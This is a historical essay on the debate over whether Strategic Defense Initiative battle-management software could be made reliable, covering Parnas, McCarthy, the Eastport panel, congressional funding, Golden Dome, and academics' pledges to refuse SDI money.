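Offutt hoped for new programming methods, but Parnas had already tried the best ones available. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rewrite a program the Navy already used, to show that the methods academics recommended would work on real software. Everyone expected the job to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither, and using them well depended on having built similar systems before, which nobody had done for SDI. Parnas wrote that he could not build the SDI software even with all the resources he wanted, and added, "I don't expect the next 20 years of research to change that fact."

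Parnas divided AI into two kinds of work. Some researchers used computers for tasks that had previously required human intelligence. He admired the best of this work but found that each solution was specific to its problem. Others built rule-based programs such as expert systems, which he thought were dangerous. Developers added a rule whenever they met a case the old rules did not cover, until nobody could predict what the program would do. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had said much the same about Strategic Computing. Parnas added that an expert system needs an expert to copy, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

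"Automatic programming" meant having a computer write the program from a description of what it should do. Parnas pointed out that people had used the phrase since the 1940s for any programming language one step above the current one. Each new language spared programmers some detail, but somebody still had to say exactly what the program should do, and could get that wrong. For SDI, nobody had the information to write a description they could trust.

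A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, the precise statement of what it should do, for every possible input. That made proof seem the best way around the problem of too many cases, but the proofs Parnas had seen covered programs well under 500 lines long that did tidy mathematical tasks. He expected long proofs to contain errors, because nobody except their authors would read them. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions. Even software with a flawless proof could fail if its specification was wrong about the enemy.

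### How many tests would be enough?

A short calculation shows how much the lack of tests matters. Suppose that a system fails in some fraction *p* of attacks, and that it has come through *n* realistic and independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit on *p*, with 95 percent confidence, the value that would make the clean record only 5 percent likely:

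(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Twenty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials. In discussing what would make software trustworthy, the Office of Technology Assessment used Parnas's example of a less than 1 in 1,000 chance that an unacceptable flaw remains after testing. By the same arithmetic, showing a failure rate that low would take about 3,000 clean trials.

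A full-scale trial of SDI would have required a mass launch of missiles and decoys by people doing their best to defeat the system, with nuclear explosions nearby. No such trial could be run, so full-scale testing could not set any upper limit on the system's failure rate. Engineers tested the earlier SAFEGUARD missile defence by firing one or two missiles at a time at an installation in the Pacific.

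Successes in ordinary trials could not simply be added together either. When a trial fails, programmers correct the program, and strictly speaking the count of successes then starts again, because the corrected program is a different one and may contain a new error. The formula also assumes that the real attack will resemble the trials, and the enemy would have every reason to make it different.

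### McCarthy and the telephone network

John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of AI and of the mathematical methods for proving programs correct, was the most eminent computer scientist to answer the critics. In a letter of 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) accused them of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. He also wrote to three members of Congress at the suggestion of Robert Jastrow, a leading scientific defender of the program.

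McCarthy's central claim in *Statement on SDI* (1985) was that no principle of computer science limits how many lines of correct code people can write. This was a good answer to Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, who had told the journal Science that there was no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines, but a weaker one to Parnas, who said that his argument did not depend on the program's size.

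McCarthy replied to the objection about testing that engineers already make reliable programs for emergencies too dangerous to stage. He said they can prove parts of a program correct, have a computer check the proofs, and simulate conditions worse than a real attack. His main example was AT&T's electronic switching program for the telephone network. He said it had 50 million lines, compared with the 6 to 10 million instructions a Pentagon study had estimated for SDI, and had worked from the moment AT&T switched it on. The 50 million figure was not very firm, since a draft from three days earlier in his *Computing for SDI* (1985) had put the program at about 10 million.

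SDI's supporters repeatedly cited the telephone network as an example of a reliable system. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, told a Senate subcommittee on 3 December that the network as a whole is more reliable than its parts. Parnas and Danny Cohen, the chairman of the Eastport group, also appeared. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reports that Parnas answered that telephone companies had used their system extensively and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. The Office of Technology Assessment later supported his first point, finding that the long-distance network had become highly dependable "only after extensive operational use and modification". This finding is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's account.

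McCarthy and Parnas agreed that nobody yet knew what the software would have to do. McCarthy thought it was too early to call the job impossible, because engineers had not chosen the sensors and weapons. Parnas thought the missing specification was the main reason the job was impossible. Each was right about a different part of the specification. SDIO could eventually settle on its own equipment, but the Soviet Union would choose the decoys, and could do so after the shield was finished.

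McCarthy came close to conceding Parnas's conclusion in *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), written for an online forum on the dangers of computers, but he used it to defend SDI. Some opponents feared that the Soviet Union would attack before the Americans could finish a shield. McCarthy thought this unlikely, partly because perhaps nobody could be sure that SDI worked, even if it worked very well.

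### The Eastport group's answer

The Eastport group met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and reported in December. Besides Cohen, of the University of Southern California, its members included Charles Seitz of the California Institute of Technology and computer scientists from Princeton and Berkeley. They concluded that the software was feasible with technology "that could be developed within the next several years". They also called battle management and its communications the "paramount" problem of strategic defence.

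The group agreed with much of what Parnas had written. They said that software of this size would certainly contain errors, that nobody could test the whole system short of a war, and that no breakthrough would produce 10 million error-free lines of code. They did not expect AI, automatic programming or proofs to be enough by themselves. They also judged that the designs SDIO's contractors had shown them would probably fail, because the software was too complicated and nobody could test it adequately. The contractors had started with sensors and weapons and planned to add the software later, at less than 5 percent of the total cost.

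The Eastport group proposed changing the shield so that it needed simpler software. Most designers had imagined one coordinated system with a complete, shared picture of every object in the sky. The group wanted to divide the satellites into small "battle groups", each able to fight on its own, under a command that would authorise firing and receive only summaries. Two battle groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but according to the panel's preliminary analysis and simulations, this would require only about 20 percent more shots while missiles were rising. The panel thought the extra shots were worth it for software that engineers could understand and test.

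If the groups are independent, engineers can test one and infer how the whole will perform. The panel noted that the United States already relied on this reasoning for its own nuclear missiles, which had never all been launched together. If one kind of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expected about the same proportion to do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. Independence would also make the 300 trials conceivable, because each trial would need only enough targets for one battle group instead of a whole Soviet attack.

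Dividing the system into separate groups removes a real source of failure, the unforeseen interaction between distant parts. But the design depends on the groups failing for separate reasons. Suppose each of ten groups has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a war. If the failures are independent, all ten groups will fail together once in ten billion wars. If the failures have a common cause, such as a decoy that fools the same recognition program in every group, all ten may fail together once in ten wars.

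The panel saw part of this danger and recommended that different companies write different software for different groups. It also wanted research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes would undermine the method. The teams would all have started from the same American guesses about Soviet decoys. Parnas told the Senate subcommittee that his criticisms also applied to decentralised designs. The panel also admitted that the groups would still have to coordinate while the warheads were coasting through space, to keep too many from reaching any one area, and that only simulation could test the software for this coordination.

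### A near-perfect shield or an uncertain attacker

Parnas and the Eastport group also had different ideas of success. Parnas asked whether the software could meet Reagan's goal of making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Eastport group did not expect the first shields, in the 1990s, to be "near-perfect", only to stop enough warheads to make the results of a Soviet attack less predictable. Even for the system of 2000 to 2010, the group hoped only that no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure an attack would succeed.

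Parnas and the physicist Herbert Lin criticised the report in Science. In reply, Cohen and Seitz (1986) denied in *Star Wars Software* that the panel had chosen deterrence as the goal. They said that the word appeared only three times in their report and that setting national policy was not their job. Still, the report's opening pages describe a defence that could be useful while letting many warheads through. SDIO took the same position. By 1988 it was telling the Office of Technology Assessment that neither it nor the president had ever aimed for a leakproof shield.

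The strength of Parnas's argument depends on the shield's goal. A shield that stops 90 percent of 1,000 warheads lets 100 through. That would be a disaster for cities, but the shield might still discourage an attacker who needed to destroy particular missile silos. Doubts about the software even help with deterrence, since a Soviet planner could not count on it failing. McCarthy had noted in his drafts that a deterrent does not need to be perfect. Parnas's argument is therefore very strong against the shield Reagan described and much weaker against a partial defence that nobody has to rely on, though whether such a defence would have been worth its price is a separate question.

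### The debate at MIT

In the autumn of 1985, CPSR's Boston chapter organised a debate at MIT titled "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Parnas and Weizenbaum spoke against Seitz and Cohen. When the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, explained that the planners wanted "a consistent distributed database" of all the missile tracks, some of the audience laughed. Keeping copies of data identical on many distant computers takes time, and there would be very little time during the battle. Bowyer later built a university course around the recording of the debate (*"Star Wars" Revisited*, 2002).

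Seitz argued that the choice of architecture mattered much more than the choice of programming method, and he outlined a hierarchy like the one in the Eastport report. According to Bowyer's *Video Review* of the recording, Cohen suggested that the software's size might even become an asset. He also offered the space shuttle as an example of a large, complex program that worked. Parnas replied that NASA can postpone a launch until the last second, but a president cannot telephone the Soviet Union and ask it to delay a war. He wanted the kind of confidence drivers have that their car will start when they turn the key.

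Bowyer reduces the debate to "We can't test it" against "We can build it" and considers Parnas's argument essentially correct. This summary is a little unfair to Seitz's side, because the Eastport group's central idea was a way to test the system in parts. But the parts might all share a mistake, and Parnas had aimed his argument at exactly that weakness. Caulkins (1985), in *SDI Debate at Stanford*, reported to an online forum that Parnas debated the question again at Stanford on 19 December, with the IBM physicist Richard Garwin also on the platform. By then, Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, had explained to general readers of Scientific American why reliable software might be impossible.

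### What Congress's own advisers found

In the budget legislation for fiscal 1986, Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study SDI, and the conference report specifically requested an analysis of the software. Parnas, Seitz and Garwin sat on the study's advisory panel, and SDIO's chief scientist attended as an observer. The panel's members did not have to endorse the result, but the agency had heard both sides at length by the time it published the unclassified version in May 1988.

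The paper concluded that there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It defined "significant" as large enough to take seriously and "catastrophic" as a drop in performance of 90 percent or more, a threshold it described as arbitrary. It also said that the software might fail the more realistic peacetime tests, and that programming methods were unlikely to improve fast enough to change the situation in the foreseeable future.

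Some newspapers overstated the agency's finding. In *The Nation: Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, the Los Angeles Times wrote that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. The agency had given no numerical probability of failure because nobody had a way to calculate one. It based its judgment on experience with other large systems. Americans had developed missile defence software only for attacking warheads at the end of their flight. SDI would also intercept rising missiles, and later warheads in space, which the agency thought would probably make its software more complex than that of any existing system.

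SDIO replied that the software problems were manageable, and that the armed forces had already deployed weapons, including Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defence, without testing the complete system. That is a fair objection to anyone who demands a full test of every weapon. But Minuteman missiles do not have to work together to be useful, and the agency considered Aegis too different from a full missile shield to serve as a model.

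SAFEGUARD is a more instructive precedent. Its designers had built in ways to cope with faults, but tests of the prototype showed that they had prepared for the wrong ones. Because the design was flexible, they fixed this in a few weeks by changing perhaps 10 percent of the operational code. This supports the Eastport group's belief in good architecture, but it also shows that experienced engineers had misjudged what would go wrong and learned this only through tests.

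### Which of Parnas's points still hold?

Software still lacks continuity, as Parnas said, but this is less of an obstacle to proof than it was. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program has about 8,700 lines, many times the limit Parnas described. A computer checked every step of the proof, so it matters little that few people will ever read it. Researchers have since proved the correctness of programs that run on several machines at once and keep working when some of the machines stop. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs. McCarthy's prediction that such proofs could help with large programs looks more plausible today than it did in 1985.

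AI has also made much of what Parnas wrote about automatic programming out of date. Current models can turn a description in ordinary English into a working program, often for users who could not have described the steps themselves, which is a bigger change than another programming language. Size is less of a barrier too. The Linux operating system's kernel has more than 30 million lines, although it owes its reliability to decades of use. Faster computers have made strict deadlines easier to meet, but an attacker can still try to overload the system.

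Parnas was right about expert systems, but he did not foresee the success of neural networks, which need examples rather than a human expert to copy. For a missile shield, the important examples are decoys that the enemy has kept hidden. A trained neural network's behaviour is also hard to predict in unfamiliar cases, which was Parnas's complaint about rule-based programs.

The missing specification remains the hardest problem. With today's tools, engineers could perhaps prove that the software will pick out every warhead that behaves in certain ways. A proof about the software cannot establish that real warheads will behave in those ways, because that depends on the enemy's engineers. Even a machine that wrote perfect code from a description would reproduce any errors in the description.

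The same gap limits simulation, on which Offutt and McCarthy relied. A modern computer can run 300,000 simulated attacks, and if the software survives them all, its failure rate in the simulation is below 0.001 percent by the 3/*n* rule. But if there is a chance *q* that the real attack will differ from every simulated one in a way that defeats the software, the upper limit on the real failure rate is about *q* + 3/*n*. If *q* is one in ten, that limit stays at about one in ten however many simulations the engineers run. The Eastport group recommended having specialists play the enemy and invent new attacks. This can reduce *q*, and AI could help, but nobody knows how to measure the *q* that remains.

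Repairing the software during a battle is less clearly impossible than it once was. An AI system might find an error and write a correction within minutes, perhaps while the warheads were still coasting through space. The commander would then have to choose between software that was visibly failing and a replacement that nobody had tried.

A shield against a full-scale nuclear attack would have to work correctly in its first battle, and Parnas said SDI would never get the chance to learn from combat. Defences against shorter-range missiles have had that chance. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a small timekeeping error in its software had grown until the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Corrected software reached the base the next day. Patriot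 batteries have fought many times since, and their makers have been able to improve them after each failure.

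## What cut back the missile shield, and did scientific criticism cause it?

The United States never built the SDI shield, so it never had to rely on the system's software in a war. Every year Congress gave the program less than the Pentagon requested. Reagan and then George Bush lowered its goals, and in 1993 the Clinton administration dropped its name. Scientists had campaigned against SDI from the beginning. Some had fought a smaller missile defence in 1969 and come within one vote of stopping it.

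### The Senate vote of 1969

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors at 17 sites that would protect American cities against a Chinese attack or an accidental Soviet launch. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who had long worked on weapons, explained in Scientific American in March 1968 how an attacker could defeat it. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon flies alongside a warhead and can look much like one on radar. The attacker could also scatter strips of wire that reflect radar waves, or blind the radars by exploding a warhead at high altitude. These tricks would cost far less than the extra radars and interceptors needed to overcome them.

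Many people near the planned sites simply did not want nuclear weapons in their suburbs. Physicists from the Argonne National Laboratory helped to organise those around Chicago. In March 1969 President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, reassigned the system to defend American missile silos, and renamed it Safeguard. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) points out that the components stayed the same.

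Software played a much smaller part in the debate. Daniel McCracken, who wrote programming textbooks, led Computer Professionals Against the ABM (anti-ballistic missile), which argued that nobody could rely on the system's computers without realistic tests. Licklider, the first head of IPTO, made a similar case in a book of essays against Safeguard, 16 years before Parnas resigned.

On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to halt Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, and construction went ahead. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites, and two years later they reduced the limit to one. The American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975. The House voted to close it the next day, and the Army deactivated it four months later. According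 to GAO, it cost too much to justify against new Soviet missiles that each carried several warheads. Bethe and Garwin had correctly predicted that an attacker could outpace the defence at lower cost, but Congress acted on this only after the Soviet Union had built the missiles.

### What the Pentagon requested and what Congress gave

SDIO began in April 1984 by taking over existing projects and first had its own budget in fiscal 1985. The table shows the Pentagon's requests and Congress's appropriations in billions of dollars, excluding a smaller sum for the Department of Energy.

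| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 21% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 20% |
| 1990 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 36% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 36% |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 30% |

These shortfalls make Congress look more hostile than it was. Appropriations more than doubled in the first two years and then stayed at about $3.6 billion until 1991, the only year they fell sharply. The requests were also ambitious. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (Conahan, 1991), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, called them "unrealistic and overly optimistic". The table's 1990 request comes from Reagan's last budget. Bush lowered it to $4.6 billion after taking office, which reduces the shortfall to about 22 percent.

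Two former directors of SDIO, Henry Cooper and James Abrahamson, wrote in a 1993 article, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), that before SDIO existed the Pentagon had already planned to spend about $15 billion, in 1993 dollars, on the same technologies between 1984 and 1988. Congress ended up giving SDI only slightly more. If they are right, Congress roughly funded the old plan and refused most of what Reagan wanted to add. They were answering the charge that SDI had wasted $30 billion, so they had a motive to make its extra cost look small. Without SDI, Congress might also have cut the old plan.

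Many of the arguments for cutting SDI had nothing to do with whether it would work. In April 1985 Representative Norman Dicks told the Los Angeles Times (*Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*) that the program should be a prime target for deficit reduction because it had spent so little of its money. Five months into the fiscal year, SDIO had spent 2.5 percent of its appropriation. In 1992 the Senate Appropriations Committee voted to take $1.3 billion from SDI and keep the Seawolf submarine, which Bush wanted to cancel. Spring (1992) objected to this trade in *Confronting Byrd's Attacks on SDI*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

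Distrust of the program also began early. In June 1985, before Parnas resigned, Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that senators plainly did not trust it. Yet they had just voted down four attempts to cut its research funding below $3 billion.

### How experts reached Congress

In April 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment published a paper on the missile shield by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter, who had seen classified material, concluded that a perfect or near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon asked the agency to withdraw the paper, but the agency had other specialists review it and stood by it.

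Congress turned some of these doubts into legal conditions. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, had said in February 1985 that a shield must survive an attack on itself, and that extending it must cost less than adding missiles to overwhelm it. Congress wrote both conditions into that year's defence authorisation act. The cost condition was essentially Bethe and Garwin's argument of 1968. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI)* (1988) lists such criteria, along with funding and the ABM Treaty, among the ways legislation shaped the program.

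Senate staff reports had a more direct link to the votes. Aides to three Democratic senators, William Proxmire, Bennett Johnston and Lawton Chiles, interviewed scientists working on SDI. They reported in March 1986 that the scientists had made progress, but not the breakthroughs officials had claimed. Johnston and Proxmire then led the attempts to cut SDI's budget. Their amendment lost 50 to 49 in August 1986. In September 1987 the Senate tied on another, and Vice President Bush broke the tie in SDI's favour. The losing side still got most of what it wanted that year, because the House had voted for a much lower figure and the two chambers compromised.

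Scientists also campaigned publicly against SDI. *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, a July 1985 article in Physics Today, describes a $90,000 advertising campaign by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had signed up 54 Nobel laureates and 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences. In its newspaper advertisement, the group called SDI technologically naive, militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and morally repugnant. Thousands of academics soon signed a separate pledge to refuse SDI money. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Laboratories, would not sign the Union's statement, which he called "more polemic than science". He thought scientists should wait for the data before taking sides.

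### The physicists' study of beam weapons

The American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, was already collecting the data. It had appointed a group of 17 to study directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. The chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, a Nobel laureate in laser physics, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. Other members came from the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and West Point. SDIO gave the group classified briefings, and government reviewers spent months checking its report for secrets before the society released it in April 1987.

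A simplified calculation shows what the group was assessing. A laser destroys a missile by heating one spot on its skin until the skin fails. Even a perfect beam spreads with distance, so if the laser has power *P*, wavelength *λ* and a mirror of diameter *D*, the intensity on a target at distance *R* is roughly

*I* ≈ *P* × (*D* / *λR*)²

A chemical laser with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres and a flawless ten-metre mirror would make a spot about half a metre wide on a missile 2,000 kilometres away. The physicists credited existing chemical lasers with a power of about 200 kilowatts. If the missile's skin failed after absorbing 10,000 joules per square centimetre, a 200-kilowatt laser would need nearly two and a half minutes to destroy it. By then, the engines of many other missiles would have finished burning. A laser 100 times as powerful would need about a second and a half.

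The group estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality. Excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet light, needed at least a 10,000-fold improvement. Even in the best circumstances, finding out whether such weapons could be effective would take a decade or more of intensive research. Gwynne reported in The Scientist, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, that SDI's supporters asked whether the group had strayed from physics into policy. The group had not declared the weapons impossible, so SDIO could answer that a gap in knowledge was a reason to fund more research.

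Funding for beam weapons shrank, but the timing makes it hard to credit the study. Congress settled the fiscal 1987 budget six months before the study appeared, and nearly half of what it cut from SDI's request came out of directed energy, according to Conahan. In March 1987 Hale (1987), of the Congressional Budget Office, showed a House committee that directed energy's share of the weapons money planned for 1988 had fallen from 56 to 51 percent in a year. Officials who had reviewed the study's draft may have known its conclusions by then. They also had another reason to move away from beam weapons, because Reagan's successor was supposed to decide in the early 1990s whether to build a shield, and interceptors that destroyed missiles by hitting them would be ready sooner.

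SDIO kept to that schedule by giving beam weapons lower priority. In 1991 it cancelled a tracking experiment called Starlab after spending $600 million on it. GAO reported separately in 1993 that directed energy technology was behind schedule. SDIO estimated that three of the main projects needed four more years and $777 million before anyone could decide whether to fund full demonstrations, but it was requesting only $103 million for all directed energy work in the coming year. The physicists' forecast had been correct. Hale had also warned that most analysts thought the less mature weapons were more likely to provide an effective defence. SDIO therefore moved further from the shield Reagan had described by favouring projects it could finish.

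### From a population shield to a limited defence

Some Pentagon strategists never expected a perfect shield. In October 1983 a panel led by Fred Hoffman, which carried out one of the studies Reagan had ordered after his speech, recommended partial defences as a useful first step. Reagan approved the outline of such a system, called Phase I, in December 1986. It was meant to disrupt a Soviet first strike and make one harder to plan, with better protection to follow.

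Pentagon reviewers then found faults in the design. A Defense Science Board panel warned in 1987 that SDIO had not worked out how the system would survive an attack or tell warheads from decoys. Its chairman, Robert Everett, had also doubted Strategic Computing. The Defense Acquisition Board, whose senior officials decide whether a weapon may proceed, worried about the "garages", large satellites that would each carry several interceptors. These satellites were expensive and easy to target.

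SDIO replaced the garages with Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of separate interceptors, each with its own sensors and enough computing power to operate autonomously if necessary. Officials told GAO that this directly answered the Acquisition Board's concerns about the garages. This is the change to SDI most clearly traceable to a technical objection, because the officials gave their reason and the new design removed the feature the Board had criticized. Public critics had been saying for years that orbiting weapons would be easy targets, but it isn't clear whether the reviewers took the objection from them. The criticism also helped the program, because this and other revisions cut the estimated cost of Phase I from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989.

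The ABM Treaty also restricted the program, regardless of whether the technology worked. It prohibited the development and testing of space-based defences, but in October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation that would allow tests of newer technologies. Sam Nunn, the leading Democrat on defence in the Senate, studied the record of the treaty's ratification and rejected the new interpretation in March 1987. Congress then withheld money for tests that relied on it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev had offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, but Reagan refused.

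The collapse of Soviet power changed the program more than any of this. A review led by Cooper recommended in March 1990 that SDI concentrate on limited attacks. In January 1991 Bush adopted the idea as Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, a system meant to stop accidental launches and small attacks from any country. GAO noted that the new threat was less demanding in some ways, but that the need for near-perfect protection put extra stress on the design. The new goal required such high reliability that officials are unlikely to have chosen it because they accepted the critics' doubts about reliability.

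The Gulf War gave the new plan support in Congress. Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and several senators visiting Tel Aviv had to take shelter. The Missile Defense Act of 1991 gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles and called for one site in the United States that complied with the treaty. It kept Brilliant Pebbles as research but excluded it from the first deployment.

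In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Clinton's Secretary of Defense, announced "the end of the Star Wars era" and renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. He had already reduced Bush's request for the following year from $6.4 billion to $3.8 billion. He explained that space-based defences were meant for "a threat that has receded".

The case that scientific criticism helped cut back the missile shield is therefore strongest for the years before 1990, when Congress held the budget flat although the Soviet threat remained. Close votes and the staff reports suggest that the criticism helped. But the deficit and the treaty dispute also gave Congress reasons to limit the program, and nobody can say how the votes would have gone without them. The change of mission in 1991 and the end of SDI in 1993 followed from the end of the Cold War.

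### Physicists and software experts

The physicists were listened to in 1969, while McCracken's group and Licklider had little influence. *Arguments that Count* (Slayton, 2013), a history of the missile-defence debates, attributes this difference to the state of physics and computing at the time. The government's leading science advisers could use physics to judge how a radar or an interceptor would perform, but they had no comparable way to analyse the risks of computers. Advisers could speak with authority about the danger of catastrophic failure in complex software only decades later, when computing had become an established science.

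In a review of Slayton's book, Cimbala (2014) highlights its idea of "arbitrary complexity". Software has to fit human institutions and plans, which keep changing, whereas the physics of a laser beam stays the same. By this account, missile defence after the Cold War was physically easier because there were fewer missiles to stop, but harder as an information problem because threats could come from more places and in less predictable forms.

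Events in the 1980s support Slayton's argument about who gets a hearing. Congress listened to Parnas and asked for its own analysis of the software. It is less clear that the software experts' new authority changed the program. Hale reported that battle management and system design rose from 10 to 12 percent of the money SDIO wanted for 1988 between two successive budget plans. If the criticism affected funding for that work, it brought in more money. In June 1988 GAO could find no cost estimate for the ground part of battle management, because SDIO had not defined that part well enough. Parnas had made a similar complaint about the missing specification, but the program continued.

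Engineers can fix a vulnerable garage, but the objection to the software, that nobody could trust it, applied to every design. It therefore gave SDIO no particular change to make, and a Congress that wanted to continue the research could treat it as one more risk. Slayton's explanation also does not fully separate the physicists' science from their other advantages. Bethe and Garwin had helped to develop nuclear weapons and had advised the government for years, so senators may have trusted them for that experience as much as for their equations.

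### The same objections to Golden Dome

President Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield in a January 2025 executive order. The project soon became known as Golden Dome. Its aims included destroying missiles before launch and as they rose, partly with interceptors in orbit. Trump put the price at $175 billion, according to Reuters' *Golden Dome Made Little Progress in 1st Year*.

Within weeks of the order, the American Physical Society published a study of missile defence that it had begun earlier with a North Korean attack in mind. The society estimated that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors, or 1,600 per missile. The number is so high because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, and very few are close enough to reach a missile during the minutes its engines burn. At the same ratio, stopping 100 missiles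 launched together from the same area would take about 160,000 interceptors. Physicists had argued over the same calculation in the 1980s. Putting satellites into orbit has since become much cheaper, but the defender must still add many interceptors for each missile an attacker adds.

Critics of missile defence have also made mistakes. *Why so many of us were wrong about missile defense*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that opponents relied too heavily on experts such as Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who spent decades explaining why interceptors would fail. Anyone who ruled out defences against shorter-range missiles was wrong, but the makers of those defences could learn from repeated combat, an opportunity the makers of a national shield did not have.

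Golden Dome's critics have had less to examine than the physicists of 1987. The Pentagon had not released a design by mid-December 2025. Senator Chris Coons, who supports better missile defences, told Roll Call that the Pentagon "owes us a clearer path forward and plan". General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, says the secrecy is necessary for security. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior officers expect AI to speed up decisions in the command system. Without a public design, outside experts cannot judge how much would depend on that AI.

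The program's first goals are narrower than a shield for the whole country. Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026) describes a first phase meant to deter a strike on American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state. The orbiting interceptors are not yet a working system, though Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, found companies competing to build them. Aerospace America's *Guetlein* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the program had its first operational site and had held two tests, and that Guetlein said it was on schedule for 2028.

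Golden Dome has received money faster than SDI did. Guetlein's office received $22.5 billion in March 2026 and had committed about 90 percent of it by August, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*. The $22.5 billion is about three-quarters of what SDI spent in nine years, before adjusting for inflation. But most of it came from a single tax and spending law, and the program still needs regular appropriations. In August, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that Guetlein had appealed to Congress for more money.

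## Do pledges and boycotts by researchers stop military work?

In 1985 thousands of academics tried to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) directly, by pledging not to work on it. The program's office, SDIO, had provoked them by recruiting on their campuses and then announcing that academics were eager to take part. The physicists who studied beam weapons and the scientists who briefed Congress, by contrast, left it to politicians to cut the program back.

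### SDIO's search for professors

In the autumn of 1984 SDIO set up an Office of Innovative Science and Technology to bring universities and small companies into missile-defence research. Its director, James Ionson, was confident they would come. "People go where the bucks are," he said, according to *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the activist magazine Science for the People, which opposed military research. The office began recruiting in earnest the following spring and soon had about 3,000 inquiries from scientists. It told potential applicants in a briefing document that the response from universities, businesses and government laboratories had been "immediate and overwhelming".

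Ionson saw political value in researchers' inquiries about SDI grants, even though asking about a grant did not mean endorsing the program. He told a meeting of university researchers in March 1985 that academics would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous". MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected publicly. *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* quotes him complaining that SDIO wanted to use universities as "political instruments" and promising that "this university will not be so used".

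Gray did not refuse the money. MIT let its professors choose their own research, including SDI research, as long as the contract did not restrict publication or access. Cornell adopted a similar policy and required anyone applying for SDI funding to state in writing that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name for publicity. Both universities were trying to keep the grants without endorsing SDI.

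David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that "no set of disclaimers" could cancel the message that every application for funding would send to Congress. If he was right, scientists could withhold their endorsement only by refusing the money.

### What the signers promised

Two junior researchers at Cornell, recent PhD David Wright and graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund, began circulating a petition among the faculty in mid-June 1985. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and the organisers later merged the two. No arms-control group had planned or sponsored the campaign.

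The signers pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and encouraged others to join them. In the version the American Physical Society published, they called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that anyone who took part would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity" at a time when the SDI Organization was seeking prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. They hoped to persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting the program.

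The pledge could therefore hurt SDI by depriving it of researchers' work or of their reputations. The organisers did not all give these the same weight. The first Cornell version said that the program depended "crucially" on individual scientists and engineers. Weissman and Kogut later described the passages about universities as less important than the rest, and said that only some campuses had used them, with Illinois among those that had not.

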